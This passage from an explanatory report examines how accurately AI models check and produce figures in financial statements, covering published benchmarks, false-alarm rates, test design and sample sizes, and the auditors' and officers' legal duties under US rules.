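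Panda then rounded the wrong figures to the same precision as the rest of the statement and tested the model again. This time the model caught 49 of the 62 errors, down from all 62, so its recall fell from 100% to 79%. Recall fell from 93.5% to 83.9% for Qwen 3 235B and stayed at 66.1% for Llama 4 Maverick. Panda did not test the other models on rounded figures, so their reported recall may also be too high.

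Claude again raised no false alarms, but this adds little evidence because the 43 clean statements were the same as before. The 79% is probably still optimistic for real work, because each faulty case contained only one random error. A real mistake can spread to several figures, and someone who falsifies accounts will usually adjust the other figures so that everything still adds up.

### What zero false alarms can hide

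No false alarms in 43 cases does not mean that the true rate is zero. With n clean cases and no false alarms, a standard 95% confidence interval (the Wilson interval) has the upper limit

z² ÷ (n + z²), where z = 1.96

For n = 43, this is 3.84 ÷ 46.84 = 8.2%, so the result is compatible with a reviewer that flags about one correct statement in twelve.

How much this matters depends on the base rate, the share of statements that contain an error. Suppose a reviewer examines 1,000 statements, of which 20 are wrong. With a recall of 79%, it catches about 16 errors and misses four. If it also flags 8.2% of the 980 correct statements, it raises about 80 false alarms, so only about one in six of its warnings is right.

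In general, if p is the base rate, r the recall and f the false alarm rate, the share of warnings that are right is

pr ÷ (pr + (1 − p)f)

The table applies this formula to the same 1,000 statements. The rates for Gemma and GPT-4.1 come from the test with telltale decimals, so these models might catch fewer errors in practice.

| Reviewer | Errors caught, of 20 | False alarms | Warnings that are right |
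|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4, if it never raises false alarms | 16 | 0 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, if it flags 1% of correct statements | 16 | 10 | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, if it flags 8.2% | 16 | 80 | 16% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10 | 205 | 5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 934 | 2% |

GPT-4.1 catches every error in this example, but it flags 954 of the 1,000 statements for a person to examine, so it saves almost no work. Worse, people who find that 98% of the warnings are wrong may stop reading them carefully.

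For at least half of the warnings to be right, the false alarm rate here must be no higher than 1.6%. Panda's 43 clean statements are too few to establish that. By the same formula, a reviewer would have to check about 235 clean statements in a row without a false alarm. A company can collect that many from past periods if people have already checked them. The rate may differ for companies with unusual statements, such as banks and insurers, so the sample should resemble the statements the reviewer will see.

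### Rules and agents on tagged filings

AuditFlow combines fixed rules with language models and works on complete XBRL filings instead of simplified statements. Wang, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *AUDITFLOW*, tested it on 1,000 violations of rules set by the same industry committee whose error messages came up earlier. The violations come from the filings of 319 companies and concern three kinds of fault:

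- **Sign:** a figure is negative although its concept does not normally allow that.
- **Calculation:** a total differs from the sum of its items, for example assets of 100 with current assets of 60 and non-current assets of 45.
- **Breakdown:** figures split along an axis, such as revenue by product, do not add up to the total.

In AuditFlow, one AI agent starts from the accounting rules and another from the reported figures. Both use tools that look up facts and run the checks as ordinary code. If their reports disagree, a third agent has them investigate further. An answer counts as correct only if it gives both the figure the company reported and the figure the rule implies.

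| System | Correct answers |
|---|---:|
| AuditFlow with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.7% |
| The checking code alone, without a language model | 86.7% |
| One agent with the same tools | 68.6% |

The checking code alone was nearly as accurate as the code and agents together. Adding the agents corrected 11 of the 1,000 answers and made one correct answer wrong. With GPT-4o the gain was only 0.3 points, and with three other models the results were worse than with the code alone. Without the checking code, accuracy on 300 of the cases fell from 88.7% to 62.0% with Claude and from 83.3% to 23.3% with GPT-6.1 Sol.

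Agents were more useful when the code had gaps. The researchers tested a checker that covered fewer sign errors and let the agents report violations it had missed. These reports raised accuracy from 69.7% to 84.3% with Claude, but lowered it from 68.3% to 59.7% with Qwen3.6-27B. With the complete checker and no such reports, Claude reached 86.7%. Improving the rules therefore raised accuracy slightly more than letting a good model fill the gaps, and it did not depend on the choice of model.

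All 1,000 cases in AuditFlow's test contain a violation, so the test cannot measure false alarms and favours agents that report extra violations. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model used for the 87.7% result, flagged all 43 clean statements in FinVerBench. A company considering such a system should first run it on filings without known errors.

The cases also favour the checking code, since it applies versions of the same rules used to identify the violations. Its score of 86.7% measures how well it reconstructs three kinds of known errors, and its accuracy on other errors may be quite different.

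### From 14% to over 80%

Models scored much lower in 2025 on Wang and colleagues' *FINAUDITING*, the benchmark whose collection method AuditFlow follows. They received long extracts of raw XBRL files and had to find a reported figure and calculate what it should have been. The best of 13 models, the financial model Fin-o1-14B, got 13.86% of 332 problems right.

Much of this failure came from formatting rather than accounting. About 71% of Fin-o1-14B's answers lacked the required format, and only 9% had a calculation error. The researchers limited every answer to 512 tokens, which may have cut off models that write out their reasoning first. But calculation errors were the main problem for most of the other models.

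Current agents do far better when they can write and run code. On 100 difficult cases selected for the AuditFlow study, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 83 with its usual tools and 91 when it also had AuditFlow's tools. GPT-6 Astra solved 85 and 93, respectively. These scores are not directly comparable with the 2025 result of 13.86%, because the cases and scoring differ, but they show that the earlier result is a poor guide to what agents can do now. Neither agent solved any of the seven cases that involved a breakdown along an axis, with or without the extra tools.

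Filings also contain many errors that are not arithmetic. Of the 4,545 error messages behind *FINAUDITING*, about 18% belong to the three common types that concern signs and sums. Many others concern the tags and their structure, such as an axis with an unsuitable member. GPT-4o correctly classified 91.8% of faulty relationships between two tags when told which two to examine. Finding wrongly chosen tags in a filing was much harder, and the best model included at least one of them among its first 20 suggestions in only 12.4% of cases.

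### Errors elsewhere in a report

Reviewers also read the text around the statements. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) introduces FinED-Bench, which contains 973 mostly Chinese financial documents with 4,123 planted errors. The errors include impossible dates, misused terms and contradictions, such as a claim of 10.9% growth followed by a table showing 5.7%. The benchmark leaves out balance sheets and income statements because checking them often requires historical data from outside the document.

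The next table covers only the errors that require reasoning across a document. Precision is the share of reported errors that are real.

| Reviewer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 28.4% | 57.4% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 40.7% | 22.6% | 29.1% |
| Human reviewers | 84.6% | 44.0% | 57.9% |

GPT-4o found more of these errors than the human reviewers, but about seven in ten of its reports were false alarms. For example, it flagged the year 2025 in a sentence about a company's first-quarter report for 2025. The reviewers missed more than half of the errors but were usually right when they reported one. A model could therefore help them by suggesting passages to reread, as long as they don't assume that each passage contains an error.

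Across all error types, GPT-4o had the highest F1 score of any model, 48.3%, compared with 63.6% for people. Its lead over other models may be inflated because the researchers had used GPT-4o to write the errors and filter out unsuitable ones. They ran the GPT models in May 2025, so the scores are also weak evidence about current systems. Long documents will probably remain difficult, however. The best score was 59.7% on short industry reports but 9.5% on bond prospectuses, which are among the longest documents in the test.

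*FinED-Bench* covers many kinds of document, whereas Ke, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SEC-FinTables*, concentrate on contradictions inside tables, such as totals that do not match their items. Their dataset has 103,395 tables, some real and some with planted errors, with labels for individual cells. They conclude that current models have "only partial competence" at this task. Since code can add up a column without mistakes, a model is most useful for working out which rows belong to which total.

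### Dividing the work

Fixed rules should check any relation that must hold and whose items are all available. They need almost no computing power, give the same result every time and catch small errors as reliably as large ones. For a tagged filing, the rules can come from the calculation linkbase, with separate rules for links between statements and for opening and closing balances. For an internal report, the finance department should test its own list of sums on several past periods. A rule that fails on correct statements needs a correction or an exception before anyone relies on it.

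The model should investigate what the rules cannot settle. If closing cash on the cash flow statement is $500 million higher than cash on the balance sheet, a rule can flag the difference, and the model can search the notes for restricted cash of the same amount and quote the passage. The model can also compare claims in the text with the tables and propose relations that the rules do not yet cover. It should have the complete statements and be allowed to abstain. It should not be able to override a failed check by itself, because a fluent explanation may be wrong.

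A person then decides whether the difference is an error and whether it matters to readers of the report. For the missing $500 million, the person opens the note and checks that the restricted cash belongs to the same company and date. The person also has to compare important figures with records outside the statements, such as bank confirmations. If a company has recorded a sale that never took place, its revenue, receivables and profit can still agree with one another, so neither the rules nor the model will find a contradiction.

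## Measuring a system's error rate

Even with automatic checks, someone has to decide whether the figures that pass are accurate enough to use. Public tests help a company choose which systems to try, but they don't measure the error rate on its own documents and questions, so the company has to measure that itself.

### From short excerpts to analysts' tasks

The early tests gave the model most of the information it needed. FinQA and TAT-QA, both from 2021, supply a table and some text from a company report and ask for a figure that often requires arithmetic. FinanceBench followed in 2023 with questions about public companies' filings. All three mainly score the final answer. Researchers still use them to compare checkers, but an analyst also has to find the right documents, choose definitions and combine several sources.

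Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* (2026) tests more of that work. It gives AI agents search tools, a calculator and up to two hours for each question, and is set at the level of a second- or third-year investment banking analyst. On 29 October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon led with 65.4%, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 58.6% and GPT-6 Astra with 53.5%. Version 2.1 has since replaced this test, and Vals AI reports that Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 68.6% on the new version.

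The type of task matters more than which leading model is used. These are the best scores in six of the nine categories of version 2.

| Task | Best model | Score |
|---|---|---:|
| Earnings analysis | Gemini 4 Argon | 84.8% |
| General quantitative questions, such as growth rates | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 81.8% |
| Disclosure analysis | Gemini 4 Argon | 74.5% |
| Accounting adjustments | Gemini 4 Argon | 60.5% |
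| Comparing the valuations of similar companies | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 52.0% |
| Financial modelling | Muse Spark 1.2 | 34.5% |

Gemini 4 Argon's score of 65.4% includes partial credit, so it is not the share of figures the model got right. Each question has several weighted checks. An answer that fails a "dealbreaker" check scores zero, while one that misses only a minor point keeps most of its score. If only answers that pass every check count, the score falls to 55.8%.

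Wang, Meinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *BigFinanceBench*, give points for each step of the work. Their 928 tasks come from 52 finance professionals, mostly current and former investment bankers and private equity investors. One task is to project the growth of the online course company Udemy's recurring revenue from businesses. The model has to find the current revenue ($527.20 million) and the share that large customers renew (97%), and add $25 million from new customers:

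527.20 × 0.97 + 25 = 536.38

This is growth of 1.74%. The final percentage accounts for about a third of the points, so a model that gets only the last step wrong still earns about two-thirds. The best of the ten agents tested scored 58.8% in June 2026.

Scores on BigFinanceBench and Finance Agent v2 do not estimate how often a system fails in ordinary use. The professionals who wrote BigFinanceBench's questions tried each one on leading agents before submitting it, because they wanted questions that those agents found difficult. GPT-5.5 scored 51.8% on Finance Agent v2, but when Hall and colleagues asked it for subtotals from annual reports, it got only three of 600 wrong.

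### Why a public score may not carry over

A model may have seen the test material in training. FinQA's questions, answers and source filings have been public for five years. Vals AI bases its scores on 450 questions that it keeps private, so models cannot memorise the answers, but they may still recall the filings. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this risk for NumTrace, although they require a citation for every number. Recall cannot help with a company's unpublished workbooks, so a system may do worse on those. Testers can check for recall by changing a figure in a copy of a filing and asking the model for it. If the model gives the original figure, it is not relying on the document.

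The reference answers used to measure a system's error rate can also be wrong. A financial analyst checked 853 of them in an early version of NumTrace and found mistakes in 33 (3.9%). The digits were right in 99.2% of cases, so most of the mistakes concerned what the number referred to. The researchers corrected the mistakes before testing the models. Otherwise, a perfect model would have appeared to get about 4% of its answers wrong, and the test could not have shown that any system's error rate was below 1%.

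Loose matching makes a system look more accurate than it is. A test that accepts errors of up to 1% would pass a figure for Apple's 2025 revenue that was $4 billion off. In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 led Vals AI's *Finance Agent v1.1* (2026) with 64.4%. It scored 51.5% on version 2, which has harder questions and stricter rounding rules.

Tools and documents can change how models rank. In NumTrace, where the models had a fixed search and no other tools, GPT-6 Astra's pass rate on binding was about ten points higher than DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's. On Finance Agent v2, which provides six tools, both scored 53.5%. The two tests also differ in their questions and in how they treat refusals, so the tools may explain only part of the change. A company that used only one ranking to choose between these models could choose badly.

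### How NumTrace's scorer failed correct answers

Scoring is hard to automate because models write the same answer in many ways. Zhu and colleagues first examined a sample of 224 numbers that NumTrace's scoring program had marked wrong for Claude Opus 5.5, and found that the program was at fault in 172 cases. For example, it misread time periods that Claude had written out in words, and counted refusals as missing answers.

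They found and corrected 18 kinds of fault in the scorer. Claude's pass rate on binding then rose from 70.8% to 93.8%, although its answers had not changed, so the scorer had caused nearly four-fifths of the apparent failures. In a new sample of 78 failures, the scorer caused only two.

The researchers found these faults by looking at Claude's answers, then used the corrected program on the other two models without further changes, so the corrections may have helped Claude most. Two known faults remain. The program can match a year to the wrong fiscal year, which probably makes DeepSeek look worse on questions about executives' deferred pay. It also mishandles one Form 13F filing in which an amendment changes the unit.

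A second financial analyst then checked 360 scored numbers against the filings. For each model, the sample had 60 numbers that had passed every check and 60 that had failed at least one. Of the 225 numbers that the program had passed on binding, the analyst found that 21 were wrong, and of the 135 that it had failed, 25 were right.

These counts need weighting, because half of the sample had failed a check while only 110 of Claude's 1,454 scored numbers had. Each passing number in Claude's sample therefore represents about 22 numbers, and each failing one about two. After weighting across all models, 4.9% of the passes on binding were wrong and 19.8% of the failures were right. The program's overall pass rate of 90.6% can then be corrected:

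0.906 × (1 − 0.049) + 0.094 × 0.198 = 0.880

The corrected pass rate is 88.0%, so the program was slightly too lenient overall, even though it also failed many correct numbers.

| Binding pass rate, weighted | Scoring program | Analyst |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.0% | 94.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.4% | 89.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 84.0% | 80.7% |

The program rates Claude and GPT-6 Astra almost equally, while the analyst puts Claude nearly five points ahead. With 120 numbers per model, that gap could be due to chance. The analyst also saw verdicts from two language models before deciding, which may have influenced the result.

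LLM judges need the same scrutiny. Vals AI uses a jury of three language models, and BigFinanceBench uses two. In *From Comprehension to Reasoning*, Zhu and colleagues had two financial experts review half of the samples marked by an LLM judge and reported 83.7% agreement. A company that uses a judge or a program should have a person check some of the answers it passes as well as those it fails, because if the person checks only failures, every correction raises the score.

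### Building an in-house test

Evaluators should test the whole system that people will use, including the converter, the search and any automatic checks. They should also define an error before anyone sees the results. For a figure, an error is a wrong value, sign, scale or binding. They should count refusals separately.

The best source of questions is a log of what people have asked, or the figures in past memos. A random sample from either reflects ordinary use, while a list of questions someone found interesting will contain too many hard ones. FAITH's method of hiding numbers that can be worked out from the tables produces more questions from a company's own reports with little effort.

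A random sample may include very few questions of the rarer kinds, so the company should divide the log by type of table and calculation and sample each group separately. In this invented example, it tests 300 figures from each group.

| Kind of figure | Share of use | Wrong, of 300 | Error rate | Contribution to overall rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Copied from a main statement | 70% | 3 | 1% | 0.7 points |
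| Ratio or growth rate | 20% | 12 | 4% | 0.8 points |
| Group total from Form 13F | 10% | 90 | 30% | 3.0 points |

Of the 900 figures, 105 are wrong, or 11.7%, but the error rate in ordinary use is 0.7 + 0.8 + 3.0 = 4.5%. Group totals account for two-thirds of the errors in ordinary use, though they are only a tenth of the figures. Without them, the error rate would be 1.7%, so the company might allow the system for everything else.

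A test should include some questions that the documents do not answer, to show whether the system invents an answer. It should also include questions whose answers are hard to find, because a system can wrongly state that a company did not disclose a figure, and without such questions a system that refuses too often looks safe.

People who know the accounts should settle the reference answers before they see the system's answers. For BigFinanceBench, one expert wrote each answer and its marking scheme, a second verified both, and the two revised the task until they agreed. The review records contain substantive comments or edits for 748 of the 928 tasks, so even experienced professionals needed a second reader. Each line of the marking scheme had to be a yes-or-no question about one thing and state the exact value and period.

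Written rules help keep the answers consistent. A programmer who had never seen NumTrace's code or reference answers applied its written rules to 110 questions and agreed on 443 of 444 items. This shows that the rules are clear, but a clear rule can still lead to a wrong interpretation of a filing.

The company should repeat the test whenever it changes the model, the instructions, the converter or the search. Newer models sometimes do worse. On Finance Agent v2, GPT-6 Sol scored 49.1%, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 53.8%. Hebbia, which builds AI for financial research, tests each new Claude model against the one it would replace, according to Anthropic's promotional customer story *Working at the frontier*.

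A model can also answer the same question differently on different days. Vals AI and BigFinanceBench therefore run every question three times. Withholding some questions from developers and adding new ones from recent reports is also useful, since developers who keep adjusting a system to pass the same questions may improve little beyond its score on them.

### How many figures to test

Suppose a system answers n questions without a mistake. If its true error rate is p and the errors are independent, the chance of this is

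(1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 1% and n = 299, the chance is 0.99²⁹⁹ = 4.95%. A system with an error rate of 1% or more would therefore pass such a test less than 5% of the time. In this sense, zero errors in 299 independent figures supports an error rate below 1% at 95% confidence. (The Wilson interval used earlier for false alarms is more cautious and would give an upper limit of 1.3%.)

If the test finds errors, it needs more figures to support the same claim.

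| Claim, at 95% confidence | No errors | One error | Two errors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Error rate below 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| Error rate below 2% | 149 | 236 | 313 |
| Error rate below 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The company has to choose a column before it starts checking. If it plans to check 299 figures, finds one error and then continues to 473, it has given the system two chances to pass, and the confidence is lower than 95%.

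A good system can easily fail the strictest version of the test, which requires 299 correct figures in a row. A system with a true error rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of passing, and one with a rate of 0.1% has a 74% chance. A company that expects a rate of about 0.5% should therefore plan a larger test that allows a few errors.

These numbers assume independent errors, but errors in financial tables tend to occur together. If a converter loses the words "in millions", every figure from that table is wrong. Suppose the test takes ten figures from each of 30 filings. Statisticians describe how similar the results within a filing are with a correlation ρ, and estimate how many independent figures the sample is worth as

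effective number = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If a test takes m = 10 figures from each filing and errors within a filing have a correlation of ρ = 0.3, 300 figures are equivalent to only 300 ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ) = 300 ÷ 3.7 ≈ 81 independent ones. Finding zero errors then supports an error rate below 3.6% at 95% confidence, rather than the 1% limit for 300 independent figures. If all ten figures from a filing are always right or wrong together, the sample is equivalent to 30 independent figures and the limit is 9.5%. A test without errors gives no information about ρ, so the safest design takes one figure from each of 299 different filings.

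### From one figure to a whole memo

A low error rate per figure can still leave many documents with a mistake. If each of the 40 figures in a memo has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is

1 − 0.99⁴⁰ = 33%

To keep this below 5%, the error rate per figure would have to be under 0.13%.

Fewer memos contain errors when the errors cluster. At an error rate of 1% per figure, a 40-figure memo has 0.4 errors on average. If errors always came in groups of four, only one memo in ten would have any, but it would have four.

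Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026) measured both rates in *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*. Four AI agents each wrote 360 memos, covering 30 large American companies over the 12 quarters from 2023 to 2025. For each memo, the agent received the company's filing, its results announcement and other official documents, and wrote 900 to 1,200 words plus a table. The researchers split the 1,440 memos into 77,272 claims, and a program compared each claim with the same documents. It labelled a claim "refuted" only if evidence for the same company, period and measure directly contradicted it.

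The column for independent errors is a calculation from each agent's average number of claims and its share of refuted claims.

| Agent | Claims per memo | Claims refuted | Memos with a refuted claim | Expected if errors were independent | Refuted claims per affected memo |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Codex (GPT-5.5) | 63.2 | 1.77% | 36.9% | 68% | 3.02 |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) | 49.8 | 1.28% | 40.6% | 47% | 1.57 |
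| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48.4 | 1.17% | 40.3% | 43% | 1.41 |
| Qwen3.8-flash | 53.3 | 1.19% | 41.1% | 47% | 1.54 |

For three of the agents, the simple formula's estimate is only slightly too high. The overestimate is larger for Codex, because its errors were concentrated in fewer memos. Codex had the highest share of refuted claims but the lowest share of affected memos, and 25 of its memos had six or more refuted claims. No other agent had more than one such memo.

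Codex's extra errors come from stating that a company had not disclosed a figure that was in the documents. These statements made up 132 of its 402 refuted claims. Without them, its refuted share would be 1.19%, about the same as for DeepSeek and Qwen. Errors can cluster when a memo repeats one mistake in several sections. Codex's memo on Home Depot's fourth quarter of fiscal 2024, for example, lists comparable sales growth as "not disclosed" in three sections, although the results announcement gives an increase of 0.8%.

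The Home Depot memo also shows how a reader who checks only that each figure exists can miss an error. Its section on the quarter's performance gives net sales of $39.7 billion and building materials sales of $52.8 billion. Sales of one product line cannot exceed the whole company's sales, so the second figure must cover a longer period, presumably the full year. The memo also reports a 0.3% fall in decor sales, then states that none of the listed items declined.

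The true number of errors could be higher than the table suggests. The program fully verified only 37% to 47% of the claims and could not settle another 5% to 11%, which do not count as errors. The unsettled claims were often about events after the quarter. People reviewed 200 refuted claims and agreed with the program on 188, so a few of the affected memos may be free of errors. The paper does not report how many "verified" claims were wrong, and still has unfilled placeholders where those figures should be.

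Luo and colleagues also count every contradiction equally, whether it concerns total revenue or a minor detail. A company that repeats the measurement should record how serious each error is. All four models now have stronger successors, so the exact rates will become outdated, but the relation between errors per claim and errors per memo will still hold.

If people will use whole memos, the company can test whole memos. If 59 memos contain no errors, the company can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of memos contain an error. This holds however errors cluster within a memo, but the memos need to be independent of one another, so they should cover different companies. With 40 figures per memo, reviewers would have to check 2,360 figures instead of 59.

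## Human review, audit and legal responsibility

A language model has no legal duties, so the people and firms that use its figures are responsible for them. Suppose a company like Apple uses a model to draft part of its annual report, and the model gives the 2024 total for operating expenses, $57,467 million, as the 2025 figure. Several parties have duties relevant to this mistake.

| Party | Duty | Consequence for the wrong figure |
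|---|---|---|
| Preparer: the company and its finance staff | Keep accurate records and publish statements that do not mislead | Has to find the error before publication, however it arose |
| Certifying officers: the chief executive and chief financial officer | Sign a personal statement about each annual and quarterly report | Need controls capable of stopping such an error |
| Auditor | Obtain reasonable assurance that the financial statements contain no material misstatement | Has to test the statements, but does not check every number |
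| Investment adviser | Act with care in the client's interest | Answers for advice based on a misread filing, even if the filing itself is correct |

A company's contract with its software vendor may let it claim damages from the vendor, but the company's duty to investors remains. On 3 December 2026 the SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, published a statement on the responsible use of AI, which the agency calls "super intelligence". The statement's title ends with "The Guiding Principles Still Hold", according to Newsroom America's *SEC Chief Accountant Kurt Hohl Addresses Responsible Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). A Chinese news summary, 观点新媒体's *美国SEC警示财报AI风险 管理层责任不得转移技术供应商* (2026), reports that under these principles management remains responsible for accurate statements and effective internal control, and cannot pass that responsibility to a technology supplier.

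An audit covers only the financial statements and their notes. Growth rates and ratios often appear in management's discussion of the year's results, which the auditor reads for material inconsistencies with the statements but does not audit. Auditors do not review analysts' memos.

### Certification and internal control

The main American duties come from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 302 requires the chief executive and the chief financial officer to certify that they have reviewed each annual and quarterly report. They must also certify that, to their knowledge, the report contains no untrue statement of a material fact and the financial statements fairly present the company's position. Both officers also take responsibility for the company's controls.

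Section 906 adds a second certification with criminal penalties. An officer who certifies a report knowing that it breaks the rules faces up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. If the officer acts wilfully, the limits are 20 years and $5 million. An unnoticed model error would not by itself meet either test. But an officer who knew the system often took figures from the wrong column, and signed without arranging any check, would find it much harder to claim not to have known the report was wrong.

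Officers cannot trace thousands of figures themselves, so many collect sub-certifications, in which more junior staff attest to the information they supplied. The accounting firm EY describes these as standard practice. If a manager signs for a figure that came from a model and nobody compared it with its source, the sub-certification provides no evidence that the figure is correct.

Section 404 requires management to assess the company's controls over financial reporting every year. At larger companies, the auditor must also report on them. The SEC estimates that its proposal would exempt about 60% of the companies now subject to the auditor's report, according to the Center for Audit Quality, which represents auditors, who would lose that work. Under current rules, exempt companies still have to assess their own controls, so more companies would rely on management alone to notice when nobody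 is checking a model's figures.

Most American companies assess their controls with a framework from COSO, a committee of accounting and finance associations. In 2026 COSO published *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI*, co-written by Scott Emett of Arizona State University (TSCPA, *Considering Recent COSO Guidance*). It sorts AI by what it does, such as extracting data, reconciling transactions or carrying out tasks on its own. It then links the risks of each use to the framework's 17 existing principles, according to Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI*. A system that reads figures from filings would come under data extraction, and a control for it might require a named person to compare each figure with its source cell before it enters the accounts. Unlike "staff review AI output", which is too vague to test, that control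 can be tested by an auditor who picks 25 figures and asks for the evidence.

Management may be unaware of some uses of AI. Michal Dusza, a deputy chief accountant at the SEC, raised this concern in June 2026, according to Ho's *SEC Staff Eye AI Reminders, Not Prescriptive Rules, for Financial Reporting*. Usually only a small group of people can change a traditional accounting system, but companies now encourage employees at every level to experiment with AI. Dusza also asked whether management knows which outside service providers use AI in systems that feed its reports. A company that tests its own model carefully may still receive figures from a payroll or valuation firm that doesn't test its model carefully.

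### Which rules bind

Regulators have mostly left existing rules in place and added guidance on how to apply them to AI.

| Body | Binding requirements | Guidance, plans and proposals on AI |
|---|---|---|
| SEC | Securities laws and SEC rules, including those under Sarbanes-Oxley | Chief accountant's statement of December 2026 |
| Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees auditors of US public companies | Auditing and quality-control standards | Staff guidance in preparation |
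| International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) | International auditing standards, where national rules adopt them | Non-authoritative guidance planned |
| UK Financial Reporting Council (FRC) | UK auditing standards | Guidance on AI in audits, published in June 2025 |
| Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) | Financial-sector laws and notices | Guidelines on AI risk, proposed in November 2025 |
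| US bank supervisors | Banking laws and regulations | Guidance on model risk, first issued in 2011 |

An SEC staff statement does not create duties. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC’s Chief Accountant Speaks on SEC and PCAOB Developments* reproduces remarks that Hohl made in December 2025, with a footnote that says staff statements have "no legal force or effect". The statement of December 2026 is therefore best understood as a reminder. Dusza had said in June that the staff would probably issue reminders and questions for companies, because AI tools vary too much and change too fast for detailed rules. That is a reasonable argument against naming particular tools or tests, but a weaker one against a general requirement to record how a model produced a figure, since such a record would be useful whatever the tool.

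The PCAOB is at an earlier stage. Its *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* lists data and technology as a research project, and the PCAOB's staff plan guidance on how companies use AI in financial reporting and how auditors use it. Amendments to its quality-control standard for audit firms take effect on 15 December 2026. The PCAOB has also changed its standards on technology-assisted analysis, but CalCPA, the California society of accountants, points out that those amendments do not specifically cover AI. Auditors therefore work from general duties, such as obtaining sufficient and reliable evidence.

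In a poll of auditors described in Accounting Today's *Auditors worry AI undermines professional judgment, trust*, 66% said that a globally harmonised framework for AI in audits was urgently needed. The IAASB held eight roundtables and chose non-authoritative guidance, which helps auditors apply the existing standards without adding to them. The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA) issued a non-authoritative practice aid in October 2026. According to Bacudo (2026), in *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors*, the aid advises auditors to find out early in an audit how far the company relies on AI, including AI outside the accounting department whose output reaches the accounts.

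Guidance can still have practical force. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) considers how well an institution follows its guidelines when assessing that institution's risk. It has proposed that financial institutions keep an inventory of their AI uses and apply stricter controls where a mistake would do more harm. The American bank guidance of 2011 introduced "effective challenge", meaning critical review by people who understand the model, are independent of its developers and have enough authority to get it changed. A junior analyst checking figures from a system championed by the finance director may understand the system but lack the authority to get it changed.

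Alongside its guidance, the FRC reported that the six largest UK audit firms were not formally monitoring how their automated tools affected audit quality. A firm in that position can document that it approved a tool, but it has no measured error rate to justify relying on the tool.

### When an error is material

An error is material if it is large or significant enough to influence someone relying on the report. Under US Supreme Court decisions, the legal test is whether there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider the fact important. In 1999 the SEC's staff explained how to apply this test to accounts in Staff Accounting Bulletin 99. Many accountants treated misstatements below 5% as immaterial. The staff accepted 5% as a first step but rejected it as the whole test, because a small error can matter if it hides a change in a trend, turns a loss into a profit,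 conceals a failure to meet analysts' expectations, or keeps a company within the terms of a loan.

Models can use a figure from the wrong year. If Apple had published its 2024 operating expenses as the 2025 figure, its operating income would have been 3.5% too high, which is below the 5% mark. But operating income would have appeared to grow by 11.8% instead of 8.0%, which would have seriously misled a reader interested in growth.

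The missing brackets around Apple's nonoperating expense make a much smaller difference of $642 million, or 0.5% of income before tax. After tax at Apple's rate of 15.6%, that is about $542 million, or nearly four cents a share. Companies sometimes beat or miss analysts' forecasts by less than that. A review policy with a single percentage cut-off would not catch either error.

Small errors also add up, so the bulletin tells companies to consider misstatements both individually and together. Auditors must keep a running list of the misstatements they find, except those that are "clearly trivial", and the PCAOB's staff plan guidance on where to set that threshold. This could matter for automated systems, because a model that makes the same slight mistake in every subsidiary's accounts can produce a hundred entries that each look negligible. Listing the entries by cause would show that they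 come from a single fault.

Intent also affects the assessment, because the bulletin warns that deliberate misstatements can be unlawful even when they are small. If a company discovers that its model rounds every expense down and leaves the error because it improves the results, the misstatement becomes deliberate.

### Audit assertions as a checklist

Auditors check whether a figure is right by checking assertions, the separate claims a company makes when it publishes a number. Guan and colleagues note that the five error categories behind their checker correspond to such assertions. A reviewer checking a model's answer against a filing can use the same assertions as a checklist.

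| Assertion | What an auditor asks | What to check in a model's figure | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | Did the transaction happen, and does it belong to this company? | The number is in the cited source, and the source covers the right entity | Bing's 5.9% operating margin for Gap, which was not in the company's release |
| Completeness | Is anything missing? | The answer includes every item, row and group member it needs | 256 Take-Two shares reported instead of 2,854,645 |
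| Accuracy | Is the amount right? | Digits, sign, scale and calculation | Apple's 321 without its brackets |
| Cut-off | Is it in the right period? | Column date, length of the period and date of the filing | 2024 expenses given for 2025 |
| Classification | Is it in the right account? | Concept and scope | Services revenue given as total revenue |

An auditor testing whether a recorded transaction took place looks for contracts, deliveries and payments, while someone checking a model's answer usually confirms only that the figure matches the filing.

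Completeness is the easiest to overlook, because following a citation shows a reviewer only what the model included. The list that Guan and colleagues match to their categories includes comparability instead of completeness, although their check of declared sums catches some omissions. A reviewer can test completeness only by checking the answer against something outside it, such as a printed total or the list of firms in a group.

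A figure can pass all five checks and still appear in a false sentence. One agent studied by Guan and colleagues reported that 43.3% of Apple's lease obligations fell due after more than five years, then called this the majority and concluded that the schedule reduced near-term pressure on cash. Auditors cover this sort of problem with a further assertion, presentation. The reviewer therefore also has to read the words around the number.

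### What a review record should contain

A review leaves no evidence unless the reviewer records what they checked. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Cautions Companies on Risks AI Poses to Financial Reporting* (2025) reports that Anita Doutt, then an acting deputy chief accountant at the SEC, called the ability to retrace an AI tool's steps a key safeguard. EY (2025) reports that SEC staff also reminded auditors to understand and document the design of any model used in a company's internal controls, and stressed human oversight of those controls.

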